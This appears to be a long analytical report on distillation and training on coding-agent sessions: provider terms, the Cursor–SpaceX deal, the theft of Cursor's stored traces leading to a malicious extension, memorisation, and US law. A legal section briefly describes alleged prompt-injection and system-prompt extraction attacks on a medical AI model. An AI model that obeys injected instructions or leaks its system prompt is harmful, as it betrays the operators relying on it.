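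Ending the contract would also have been a poor way to protect OpenAI's output, because OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and a cutoff would not have deleted any sessions that Cursor had already stored. Even a 5% share could be substantial, since 5% of a trillion tokens of session data is 50 billion, two and a half times as many as in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. However, most of those tokens would be code that the agent read, and some users' privacy settings would have stopped Cursor from keeping their data.

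Cursor would also have kept receiving new output from OpenAI's models after the cutoff, because requests made with a user's own API key still pass through Cursor's servers. The contract for that output is between OpenAI and the user, so OpenAI would have had no current supply agreement with the company handling the text. A new agreement with stronger restrictions therefore probably protects OpenAI better than the cutoff would have, provided OpenAI can check whether SpaceX complies.

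### What the standard terms allow

The large providers' standard terms all give the customer the output, or at least make no claim to it, but forbid using the service or its output to build a competing model. The quotations below come from versions in force in 2025. Providers revise these terms often, and a customer as large as Cursor can negotiate its own terms.

| Company | Who owns the output | Competing models | May a tool maker train on sessions written by its models? |
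|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | the customer | no using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | not for a competing model; in-house classifiers are allowed |
| Anthropic | the customer | no using the service "to train competing AI models" | not for a competing model without Anthropic's approval |
| Google (Gemini API) | Google makes no claim to it | no using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" | not for a competing model |
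| xAI | the customer | similar to OpenAI's terms, according to OpenAI | not for a competing model, unless xAI agrees, as it did for joint training with Cursor |
| Cursor | the user | suppliers' restrictions apply to their models' output | yes for the user's own content, if the user agrees; suppliers' output remains restricted |

A customer can own a text and still not be free to train on it, because the customer promised not to in exchange for access. That promise applies whoever owns the text. The customer can publish the output, delete it or sell software containing it without breaking the promise.

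OpenAI's wording covers competing models, while Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid using Claude to build "a competing product or service". Read literally, that could include a coding tool that competes with Claude Code. Cursor is such a tool, so on that reading it needs Anthropic's approval to do its ordinary business.

None of these phrases makes clear when a model competes. Composer does, because users choose it from the same menu as GPT and Claude. A small model that a bank trains to review its own code is harder to classify, because the bank never sells it but may use it in place of some purchases from OpenAI. The bank's lawyers would probably tell it to ask OpenAI first, so a vague restriction can deter training that a provider would not object to.

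### The same code under three sets of promises

When a tool maker trains its own model on how users react to that model's suggestions, as Cursor did with Tab, it needs only the users' permission, because no outside supplier's model generated the text.

Sessions that use more than one model complicate this. A user might have GPT-6 fix the login bug and then switch to Composer to write another test. Training would adjust only the probabilities of Composer's tokens, but GPT-6's edit would be part of the context in which Composer wrote them. A ban on using output to develop a competing model could cover this if read strictly. But so many recent codebases contain model-written code that the same reading would also cover training on almost any of them, and a provider would have trouble defending it.

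Using a supplier's model as a judge is much harder to defend. If GPT-6 grades Composer's edits and Cursor trains Composer on the grades, Cursor is using OpenAI's output to improve a competing model. The restriction covers more than imitation, so it can apply even though Composer isn't trained to predict GPT-6's text.

The standard terms forbid a tool maker from fine-tuning its model on edits that a supplier's model wrote and users accepted, if the new model competes with the supplier's. Users cannot waive the supplier's conditions, even for edits they have accepted and own.

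The tool maker could keep the user's request and the test but have its own model write a new edit, as SpaceXAI did when it had Grok 4.5 regenerate sessions for Grok 4.6. This removes the supplier's wording from the training data. The supplier might still object if its model wrote the test, because the test determines which attempts receive a reward.

An exception in OpenAI's 2025 business terms allowed customers to use output to train models that mainly sort or label data, as long as nobody outside the customer's company received those models. Training a classifier on GPT's edits to predict which ones users will accept therefore seems permitted. But if a tool maker then used the classifier's scores as rewards for a coding model it sells, OpenAI's output would have helped to develop a competitor. A court or an arbitrator would have to decide whether the exception covers that use.

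For Cursor, the negotiated agreement decides these questions, and the protections announced in December may well address some of them.

An outsider might also train a model on a public repository containing code that Claude or GPT wrote. The developer who requested the code is still subject to the provider's terms, but publishing code is an ordinary use of it. The outsider may never have agreed to those terms. Many outsiders do have an OpenAI account, but OpenAI's terms define output as what customers receive in response to their own input, which on a natural reading excludes code that somebody else generated. The outsider must still follow the repository's licence.

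The outsider's position is harder to defend if it arranged the publication. For example, a laboratory might pay a thousand developers to record their sessions with Claude and post them, then download the collection. The developers would be breaking Anthropic's terms if they took part in order to train a competing model, and the laboratory could not plausibly claim to have found the sessions by chance.

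A tool maker can therefore be barred from training on a line of code it delivered, even though a stranger who finds the same line on GitHub is free to train on it. This gap harms providers less than it might seem to, because the public repository usually contains only the finished edit, while the rest of the session stays in the tool maker's records.

### Whether Cursor's data reached SpaceX

Those records also contain customers' code, so Cursor's customers had their own reasons to care about the purchase. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before Grok Bot launched in August. Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a general-purpose agent with the internal code name "Sand", according to Kay's *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as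 SpaceX Acquisition Nears*.

This shows that staff had a concern serious enough to investigate, but not that confidential data reached SpaceX or that anybody trained a model on it.

The question was sensitive because Cursor and xAI were still separate companies, and earlier guidance had told staff that the two must operate independently until regulators cleared the purchase. The guidance allowed xAI engineers to share data and code with Cursor for training their joint model, but not for unrelated work. Staff therefore had to track what each file was for as well as which company held it, and an engineer working on both a joint model and a separate product could easily make a mistake.

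If complete sessions had crossed that boundary, they would also have included any text written by OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A single transfer could then have broken promises to both the customer and the model provider.

A different incident is easy to confuse with this one because it involved an earlier SpaceXAI coding assistant that was also called Grok Build. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that a researcher found in July that this tool was sending entire code repositories to company storage, and that SpaceXAI said it would delete the data. The incident shows that a coding tool can collect far more than the model needs to answer a request. It is not evidence about the transfer that Cursor's staff investigated, because the fault was in SpaceXAI's own tool, before the editor formerly known as Cursor took over the name.

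### Do these restrictions suppress competition?

The leading American providers impose similar restrictions, so a new company can't avoid them by switching suppliers. It can pay to use a frontier model for almost anything except building a replacement for that model. This is a serious objection to such terms, especially in coding, where the providers also sell their own tools. IDC argued that OpenAI's withdrawal turned access to models into a means of competing and strengthened Codex.

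Customers have little protection if a provider drops them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the European Union's cloud-switching rules help customers only when they are the ones leaving. Truell's phrase about neutral infrastructure reflects the same worry, that a tool maker may spend years designing its product around a supplier's models and then find that the supplier regards it as a rival.

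Cursor is a mild example of losing a model supplier because it had other suppliers, its own models and a wealthy parent, and OpenAI's models handled a small share of its traffic. A start-up that relied on one model for most of its traffic would be in much more trouble, even with 76 days' notice, and less likely to get a new agreement.

The providers' best answer is that copying a model costs far less than developing one. Shen and colleagues estimate that a SWE-smith trace costs about $0.52, so 100,000 traces would cost about $52,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. If anyone could turn those traces into a rival product, providers would have less reason to invest in the next model. Competitors can still do their own research, and they can learn from open-weight models whose licences permit it, as most of the academic groups did in 2026.

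This is a good argument for restricting bulk training on a model's output, but a much weaker one for a ban on building any competing product. Such a ban can stop a company from using the best available coding assistant for ordinary engineering. OpenAI's staff used Claude Code in 2025, and using it to fix a billing page, for example, would not have helped train GPT-5.

Providers also cite safety. In its August notice, OpenAI mentioned a "new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra, and Anthropic warns that distilled models may lack safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but a ban aimed at competitors doesn't address it well, because other customers can also train dangerous models and release them without safeguards. Terms written for safety would apply to everyone who trains on the output and would set conditions for the resulting model, such as testing before release.

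A provider could instead sell the right to train on its models' output. Companies can evidently put a price on such cooperation, since SpaceX was prepared to pay Cursor $10 billion for their joint work if it didn't buy the company, although that sum covered much more than data. But some licences that would benefit society wouldn't be worth selling. Suppose, using invented figures, that training on a provider's output would be worth $20 million to a new company. Prices would then fall, which would save customers $60 million and reduce the provider's profit by $50 million. Society would gain $30 million overall, but the two companies wouldn't reach a deal because the new company would pay at most $20 million and the provider would want at least $50 million.

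That calculation favours the critics only if it assumes the model already exists. If the provider had expected to lose the $50 million, it might have spent less on the model, and customers could have lost more than the $60 million they saved. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much providers would cut their investment if rivals could train freely on their output. The Cursor case offers little evidence on that, because OpenAI kept its models available under tighter restrictions instead of looser ones.

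## The theft of Cursor's stored coding sessions

Contracts and terms of service that limit how a tool maker uses its stored sessions don't stop others from stealing them. In October 2026, an attacker copied coding sessions that Cursor had kept for training models and used credentials in them to get into other systems. The attack ended with a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace.

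### From a vendor's key to a fake extension

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Cursor used it for both and had given it an access key to an online storage bucket that held traces. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, describes the attack in four steps.

1. The attacker obtained the key, which Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket. The bucket was read-only, so the attacker couldn't use this key to alter the training data.
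2. A few of the traces contained API credentials that nobody had redacted. These let the attacker into some of the online business software that Cursor uses.
3. There the attacker found archived source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
4. On October 29, the attacker used a credential stolen from an internal system to place modified copies of the Claude Code extension in the marketplace's cache, which stores copies of extensions for download.

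The cache normally serves extensions from a public registry, Open VSX. The malicious copies were never in that registry, so anyone who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

Cursor doesn't explain why credentials in users' coding sessions opened its own business software. Its engineers use the product themselves, so some of the traces may have been theirs. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so at least one credential had probably been valid for many months.

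Fireworks reported two breaches that could have exposed the key. In the first, discovered on October 6, the attackers used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). In the second, they attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On October 24, they used access from that attack to run their own job on those machines, which exposed more customer data. Cursor hasn't specified which breach exposed its key.

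The malicious extension was available for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says the extension sent the attacker details of the user's computer, including the names of environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords. It also tried to set up permanent remote access. On most machines this failed because the extension lacked administrator rights, but it still left behind the attacker's login key and scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled the extension. Cursor therefore told affected users to replace every credential reachable from the machine.

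### How much the attacker took

| Kind of exposure | Extent reported by Cursor |
|---|---|
| Coding traces | fewer than 0.05% of users, none of them in Privacy Mode |
| API credentials in traces | less than 0.01% of customers |
| Malicious extension | at most 5,000 users may have received it |

A theft that affects a small percentage of users can still yield a large training set. Cursor does not say how many users the percentages are based on or how many traces there were, but 0.05% of every million users is 500 people. If each of them had 200 sessions in the bucket (an invented figure), the attacker would have 100,000 sessions, as many as in the largest of the open experiments.

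Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems, its app or official updates, live requests, any other extension, customers' code repositories, or the prompts and code of users in Privacy Mode. But a trace contains the text of the files that the agent opened, so the attacker could have read parts of a private repository without getting into the repository itself. Privacy Mode couldn't protect a password that a user had emailed to Cursor's support team.

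Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes a Fireworks spokesperson who named Cursor among the customers Fireworks was helping with the incident. Fireworks also confirmed that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. These statements support the first step of Cursor's account, but the percentages and exclusions come from Cursor's own investigation. Cursor hired outside forensics experts to support that investigation, but no independent report appears to have confirmed its figures.

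According to 杨, Fireworks also said it had no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from its service for running models, which doesn't retain them by default. This is consistent with Cursor's account because the stolen traces were in a separate bucket for sharing data.

Early findings in such investigations often change. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says Fireworks told Notion, a maker of workplace software, on November 2 that attackers had accessed a small data set. Notion found only synthetic test data in it. Four days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and Notion eventually found AI chats from less than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Cursor had investigated for two weeks before it published its figures, so a large revision is less likely but still possible.

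### Stolen traces as training data

The stolen sessions contained users' private code and secrets such as passwords. Users can replace a leaked password, but they can't undo the exposure of their code.

The traces are also ready-made training data. Closing suspicious accounts or blocking attempts to extract reasoning doesn't stop someone who already has the recorded sessions from training on them, because that person doesn't need an account or send any requests. Cursor hasn't disclosed which models were used in the stolen sessions, but the sessions may well include output from OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models.

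There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on the stolen traces, and the known facts suggest other motives. Fireworks attributes the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group and describes its incidents as part of a wave of LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen such attacks result in over $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day. Such criminals would want the credentials more than the coding sessions. However, Fireworks hasn't identified the attacker in the second breach, and Cursor hasn't named its attacker.

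The attacker could also sell the traces to someone who trains models. Anthropic reported that SenseTime bought other people's Claude transcripts, which suggests some demand for such records. A leading laboratory might not pay much for the stolen traces, since most are from 2025 and newer models have surpassed the ones that wrote them. Any sessions with closed models would also lack the models' raw reasoning, so they would be more useful to a developer with a weak agent.

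If Cursor still has the original traces, it may be able to recognise a model trained on them. It could run a membership test, but the leaked credentials would be better evidence. A random key of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so a model that completes one correctly was almost certainly trained on it. But a careful buyer would remove the credentials before training, and a correct completion would prove nothing if the key had also appeared on a public website.

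### What users agree to

Cursor says that it was permitted to use all the stolen traces for training. Agreeing to training also meant that Cursor could keep copies of users' code for months and give a vendor access to them. Users who agree to training may assume that the company discards their code once a model has learned from it.

The main coding tools have different default settings. The Copilot row below describes the policy GitHub announced in March 2026, and the Codex row describes OpenAI's policy in 2025.

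| Tool | Training on personal accounts | Training on business accounts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | yes, when Privacy Mode is off | same setting, which administrators can enforce | most of the stolen traces dated from 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot | yes by default from April 24, 2026; users can opt out | no, on Business and Enterprise plans | for business users, nothing from prompts in the editor and up to 28 days elsewhere |
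| Claude Code | the user chooses | no, unless the customer opts in | normally 30 days, or five years for consumers who allow training |
| Codex | yes by default; users can opt out | no, unless the customer opts in | up to 30 days for most API traffic |

The choice Anthropic offers consumers isn't quite neutral, because the switch was already on when it asked existing users in 2025. All of these companies give businesses stronger protection, or at least a way to enforce it, so most of the sessions available for training come from individuals.

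That is a problem when people work on code that belongs to someone else. A freelancer who uses a personal Copilot account on a client's project may let GitHub train on the client's code without the client knowing. The same is true of an employee who uses a personal account instead of the company's. The default setting leaves the decision to the user, who in professional programming is often not entitled to make it.

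Privacy settings also don't carry over between tools. A developer who runs the genuine Claude Code extension inside Cursor is using an Anthropic account, so Cursor's Privacy Mode doesn't change what Anthropic may do with the session. Opting out later can stop new training, but it can't retrieve a stolen copy or remove what a finished model has already learned.

### Why secrets are hard to remove

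Coding sessions are especially likely to contain secrets, because an agent reads secrets while working. If the login bug comes from a bad setting, the agent may open a configuration file that also contains the database password. The password is then in the trace, although the user never typed it. Notion's exposed chats didn't include the results of tool calls, so most passwords in them would have been pasted in by users.

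Cursor evidently redacted some secrets, since it describes the exposed credentials as ones that had not been redacted. Many API keys begin with a fixed prefix that a scanner can search for, but ordinary passwords don't, and a key may be split across lines or encoded by a script. Even a low miss rate is a problem, because this attacker needed very few secrets. If 2,000 traces each contained one secret and a scanner independently caught 99.9% of them, it would miss two on average and have only a 14% chance of catching them all.

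Redacting a secret before saving the trace is safer than searching for it afterwards, because no unredacted copy exists to steal. A good method replaces every occurrence of a given secret with the same placeholder. The trace still shows that the agent read a password from one file and used it in a later command, so a student model can learn the procedure without seeing the password. After the attack, Cursor added secret scanning to all its code repositories and expanded scanning to other internal data.

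Credentials that expire quickly would have helped even if the redaction failed, because a key valid for one day is useless in a trace from the previous year. Users and their employers control how long their own keys last, so they don't have to rely on the tool maker's scanner.

### Short retention and narrower vendor access

Deleting traces after 30 days would have removed nearly everything the attacker copied. At a steady rate of use, a five-year archive contains about 60 times as many sessions as a 30-day one, so a theft could be much larger under Anthropic's longer retention period for consumers. However, deletion makes training harder because developers want to reuse old sessions when they train a new model. They also need the original text to run membership tests or to investigate why a model behaves strangely.

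Deletion also has to reach every copy. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks' systems on November 4, eleven days after the second breach. This was prudent, but it could not remove any data the attackers had already taken.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recommends that companies give vendors only the data they need, with narrow keys that work only from expected networks. Cursor had apparently followed part of this advice, since its key opened a read-only bucket set aside for sharing. Cursor has since expanded its network restrictions to make a stolen key harder to use from other networks.

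Those restrictions would not have stopped an attacker working from inside Fireworks' own machines, as happened on October 24, because the requests would have come from an expected network. Monitoring can also miss a thief who copies a whole data set with a valid key, because a training job is supposed to read the whole set too. According to David, Uber, another Fireworks customer, reported that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data and that its alerts never went off.

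A company could issue the vendor a new key for each training run and cancel it when the run ends. The attacker would then have had hours or days to use the key instead of months. Better still, the vendor could train inside the tool maker's own systems, although this gives up some of the convenience of hiring a vendor.

### When a model repeats private code

Even if nobody steals the stored traces, a model trained on them may reproduce parts of them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Memorisation increased with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the data, and the length of the prompt used to extract it.

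Code models do this too. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023) reports recovering 47% of a set of test passages from a 16-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose passages that were likely to be extractable, so the model would repeat a far lower share of all its training code. Both studies tested models trained on public text and code. They show that the risk is real, but they are a poor guide to its size for newer models trained on private sessions.

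How much private material a student model memorises from traces probably depends heavily on how the developer trains it. Ordinary fine-tuning masks the private files that the agent read, so the student isn't trained to predict them and should memorise little of them. The student is still trained to predict edits and commands, which may copy a private function or include a password. If the developer instead pretrains on whole sessions, as it would on web pages, the student learns to predict the private files as well.

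Repetition is a particular risk with agents because the harness resends the whole session at every step. A developer who saves each request as a separate training example, and trains on all the agent's tokens in it, could train on an early command up to fifty times in a fifty-step session. Removing the duplicates is easy and reduces memorisation.

Suppose a student model has seen a ten-token password often enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.9. Someone who supplies the right preceding text would then get the whole password in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). An outsider rarely knows that text, but a former employee or a contractor on the project might. The same person could also try to recover a distinctive private function, which changing the password would not protect.

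## US law and government action on distillation

Copying sessions out of another company's storage with a stolen key, as Cursor's attacker did, is plainly illegal. American courts have said almost nothing about paying for a model, saving its answers and training on them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) observed that model developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had never asked a court for damages or an injunction. No frontier developer appears to have sued a rival over distillation since then, and no prosecution is publicly known.

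Lawyers therefore argue from older disputes, mostly about scraping, the automated copying of websites. Variant's *License to Distill* covers these cases in the most detail. Variant, an investment firm, wants distillation to be legal, but its conclusions are close to Henderson and Lemley's. It treats getting the output and training on it as separate acts, because the law restricts deceptive access much more than training.

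### Breach of contract

A provider that sues for breach of contract must show that the collector agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The first two are usually easy to show. Customers click to accept the terms when they open an account, which courts routinely treat as agreement, and the large providers all forbid training a competing model. Anthropic also forbids customers to share credentials or get around its protective measures.

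Loss is harder to show. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal court in California accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data, which had scraped X's site and sold the data, but dismissed the contract claim. The only loss X had properly described came from the copying and selling, and the court held that copyright law governed that. A model provider could have the same problem with a collector who paid the normal price for every token, since the provider received its full charge for access. The provider has a stronger claim if the collector used a shared subscription. If a $200 plan is used for work that would cost $3,000 at the usual price per token, the provider has arguably lost $2,800, regardless of how the answers were used. That is still a tiny sum compared with what the provider might lose to a successful rival.

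The court relied on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law in areas that federal law governs. Copyright is federal law and contract is state law, so a collector can argue that a contractual ban on training amounts to a ban on copying, which only copyright law can impose. The argument can work even if the output has no copyright.

Most courts reject the argument that copyright law preempts such contract terms when it rests on the wording of the Copyright Act alone, because a contract claim requires a promise by the defendant, while copyright binds everyone. Bright Data won on the broader ground that enforcing X's terms would frustrate the purposes of copyright law. X had disclaimed ownership of its users' posts, then used standard terms to stop anyone from copying them. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise give customers ownership of the output and restrict its use with standard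 terms. Their position is somewhat better than X's because their customers pay for access, whereas the leading cases of this kind involved free public websites.

The court also said that negotiated contracts between sophisticated companies don't raise the same concern. OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX should therefore be easier to enforce than the terms an individual developer clicks through.

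Anthropic would have particular difficulty arguing against preemption, because it has argued for it in another case. Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its site in breach of its user agreement, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, where Anthropic has raised preemption again as a defence. No formal rule prevents Anthropic from taking the opposite position when it is the one suing, but the defendant would quote its earlier arguments.

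A collector could also challenge the ban on competing models under competition law. In Crowder v. LinkedIn, a court let a claim proceed on the allegation that LinkedIn gave companies access to its programming interface only if they promised not to compete. The judge noted that the actual agreements might contain no such promise. No court has ruled such conditions illegal. The collector would have to show harm to competition as a whole, which is difficult when anyone can download a capable open-weight model.

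The terms' most practical weakness is that they don't "run with" the output, as Henderson and Lemley put it, so they don't bind someone who gets it secondhand. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought its Claude transcripts from vendors. Anthropic would have a contract claim against any vendor that had accepted its terms, but to hold SenseTime liable it would probably have to prove that SenseTime and the vendor had acted together.

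### Copyright

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't make a model's output copyrightable, as Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* recounts. An edit that Claude writes in response to a one-line request therefore probably belongs to nobody. Some scholars argue that a machine's builders or users can often count as its output's authors, but this would not help Anthropic much, because its terms assign any rights in the output to the customer.

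A provider could argue instead that copying the output infringes the copyright in the model's weights or in its selection of training data, because the output derives from them. Variant expects both arguments to fail because a training process, not a person, sets the weights, and gathering most of the public internet isn't a creative selection. Other people also own most of that material. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to the reverse engineering that courts allowed in Sega v. Accolade and Sony v. Connectix, where the companies wanted to learn how a product worked rather than copy its expression.

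The programmer has a better copyright claim over a coding session than the provider does. People wrote much of the code that an agent reads. A user who rewrites part of an accepted edit may also own the rewritten part, if it is original enough. A laboratory that trains on whole sessions could therefore infringe the rights of the user or the user's employer without infringing any of Anthropic's.

The laboratory would then argue fair use, which permits some copying for a new purpose. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a court accepted this defence for training on books, and Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle the authors' piracy claims. In Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, another court rejected the defence for a start-up that had copied a competitor's legal summaries to train a rival research tool. ROSS looks closer to distillation because the start-up used the copies to compete with their owner, but people,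 not a model, wrote the summaries, and the judge limited the ruling to AI that doesn't generate text. ROSS has appealed. A frontier developer would also be reluctant to argue that fair use is narrow, since it needs a broad reading to defend its own training.

### Trade secrets

To win a trade-secret claim, a provider must identify information that is valuable because it is secret, show that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and show that the defendant acquired it by improper means. Federal law counts misrepresentation as improper means, which fits opening thousands of accounts under false names. But it is hard to call an ordinary answer a secret when anyone can sign up and ask the same question.

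The most helpful precedent for a provider is Compulife v. Newman (2020). Anyone could request an insurance quote from Compulife's website, and the defendants used a bot to collect millions of them. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that the collection as a whole could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that taking so many with a bot could be improper. By analogy, 13 million answers from Claude might together reveal something that no ordinary customer could learn, even though a single answer reveals no secret.

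Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that the analogy to Compulife holds. The defendants in that case were reconstructing a proprietary database that Compulife had already compiled, whereas a language model doesn't store a list of answers but writes each one on request. The case also involved allegations of copied software code. Sokhansanj concludes that a claim based on distillation as the providers describe it is very unlikely to succeed under current law.

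Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if collectors could get complete hidden reasoning, agent traces or token probabilities, but that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that collectors did extract hidden reasoning. Both companies withhold the exact text, which helps to show that they take reasonable steps to protect it. OpenAI also found that student models learn more from exact reasoning than from summaries, which is evidence that keeping the reasoning secret has commercial value.

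A trade-secret claim would therefore be much stronger against the people behind the July campaign than against someone who saved a model's edits, but it could still fail. A court might ask what is secret about the way a model fixed one login bug, and the provider would have to argue that thousands of such records together reveal something about its methods. No court has yet accepted that a model's output can be treated as equivalent to the secrets behind it.

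The medical AI company OpenEvidence raised related questions in two lawsuits. In February 2025 it accused Pathway Medical of extracting data with a prompt injection attack, a message worded to make a model ignore its instructions, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law. It also accused Doximity of using false medical credentials to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompts, the hidden instructions that guide a model. These suits concern a small amount of text that the owner meant to hide, so the secret is easier to identify than in a case about millions of ordinary answers.

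European law raises similar questions. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) considers distillation under contract law, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the Digital Markets Act. The directive generally treats studying a publicly available product as a lawful way to learn its secrets, which favours a collector who uses only ordinary answers. The Digital Markets Act would limit a provider's terms only if the European Commission had designated the provider as a gatekeeper, a category for very large platforms.

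### Computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. The government can prosecute violations, and victims can sue. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't break the Act by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has therefore broken a contract but probably not the Act. The same goes for a developer who sells recordings of their own sessions.

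False accounts can change this, especially after a ban. Courts in scraping cases have accepted that someone who returns after losing access does so without authorisation. Sokhansanj also cites United States v. Cuomo, in which an appeals court affirmed the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The case only partly resembles distillation, because those defendants obtained records about other people, while a collector with a false account gets answers to its own questions.

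A provider's legal case is much stronger if it closes a collector's account and the same people then open another. When a collector opens its first account under a false name, the provider may not have blocked anybody yet. To use Zhipu's alleged rotation through accounts in court, Anthropic would want to show which accounts it had already closed and that the same people opened the replacements.

A private plaintiff also needs at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defences, and a large provider would easily spend that much. Other courts require harm to the computers themselves, which a collector who pays for each request does not cause.

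Claims for unjust enrichment (unfairly benefiting at someone else's expense) also depend on how the defendant accessed the material. A court dismissed such a claim against Meta because the authors alleged only copying. Reddit's claim against Anthropic survived the preemption argument because it also alleged bypassed safeguards and misrepresentation.

Winning a lawsuit may achieve little when the defendant is in China, where American judgments are rarely enforceable. Variant calls this a right without a remedy. A judgment would be easier to enforce against a proxy service with servers or bank accounts in the United States.

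### Edits, hidden reasoning and stored sessions

| Theory | Edits and commands that the customer sees | Reasoning that the provider hides | Sessions that a tool maker stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | usable against a customer who trains a rival model, but open to preemption | better, if the customer also bypassed a protection | usable against a vendor that misuses them, but not against a thief |
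| Copyright | weak for the provider; the user may own some parts | weak | best for the owners of the code in the files |
| Trade secrets | weak, because every customer gets them | the provider's best case | strong for the tool maker and its customers |
| Computer fraud | depends on false accounts or an evaded ban | uncertain for a customer with a valid account | strong against someone who used a stolen key |

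Whether collecting a model's reasoning counts as unauthorized access is uncertain and depends on how the collector gets it. Persuading a model to repeat its thoughts uses an input open to every customer, while defeating encryption is closer to breaking a lock. Under Van Buren, a court would probably ask whether the collector had entered a part of the system that was closed to it, but a model's reasoning isn't clearly a "part" of a computer.

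The model provider often never has the records of which edits users accepted. If a tool maker keeps these records private, they could be its own trade secret, but a merged pull request in a public repository is not secret.

The law gives providers the least protection for the text they must show every customer, but student models trained by Kopiczko and colleagues learned a good deal from such text alone.

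### What the government has done

By early December 2026, the federal government had issued many accusations, warnings and proposals about distillation but had not penalised anyone specifically for it, as far as is publicly known.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | not law |
| April 23 | White House memorandum on distillation | a policy statement without penalties |
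| April 24 | State Department warnings to other countries and a message to Beijing | reportedly sent |
| July | White House accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable | no sanction on Moonshot by mid-October |
| September 8 | joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | recommendations only |
| October 22 | report of a bipartisan bill on federal guidance | proposed |
| November 19 | licensing rule for Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips abroad | in force, but aimed at computing power |
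| November 24 | report that an Alibaba unit had joined the Entity List | in force, but over chips |

The memorandum, NSTM-4, commits the administration to share information with AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes these measures as first steps and argues that the Chinese laboratories will change their behaviour only if they face serious consequences.

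The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would go further and would work in stages. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch would identify the companies that had extracted capabilities from American closed models, along with the providers of false accounts.
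2. It would put the companies on a public list and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. Officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.
4. The president could also freeze a company's American assets and block dealings with it, but would not have to.

The bill would also create a voluntary, confidential channel for providers to report campaigns. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

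In June, Huizenga drafted the measure as an amendment to a larger bill. Its text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) distinguishes legitimate research involving closed models from "model extraction attacks". The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the aim but recommends further changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. On November 15, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

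The October proposal is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter distillation by foreign actors (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

In July, a top White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. The accusation led to speculation about sanctions. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight model company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November it listed Alibaba's unit Apex over restricted chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. Alibaba says Apex never diverted any such chips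 and plans to fight the listing.

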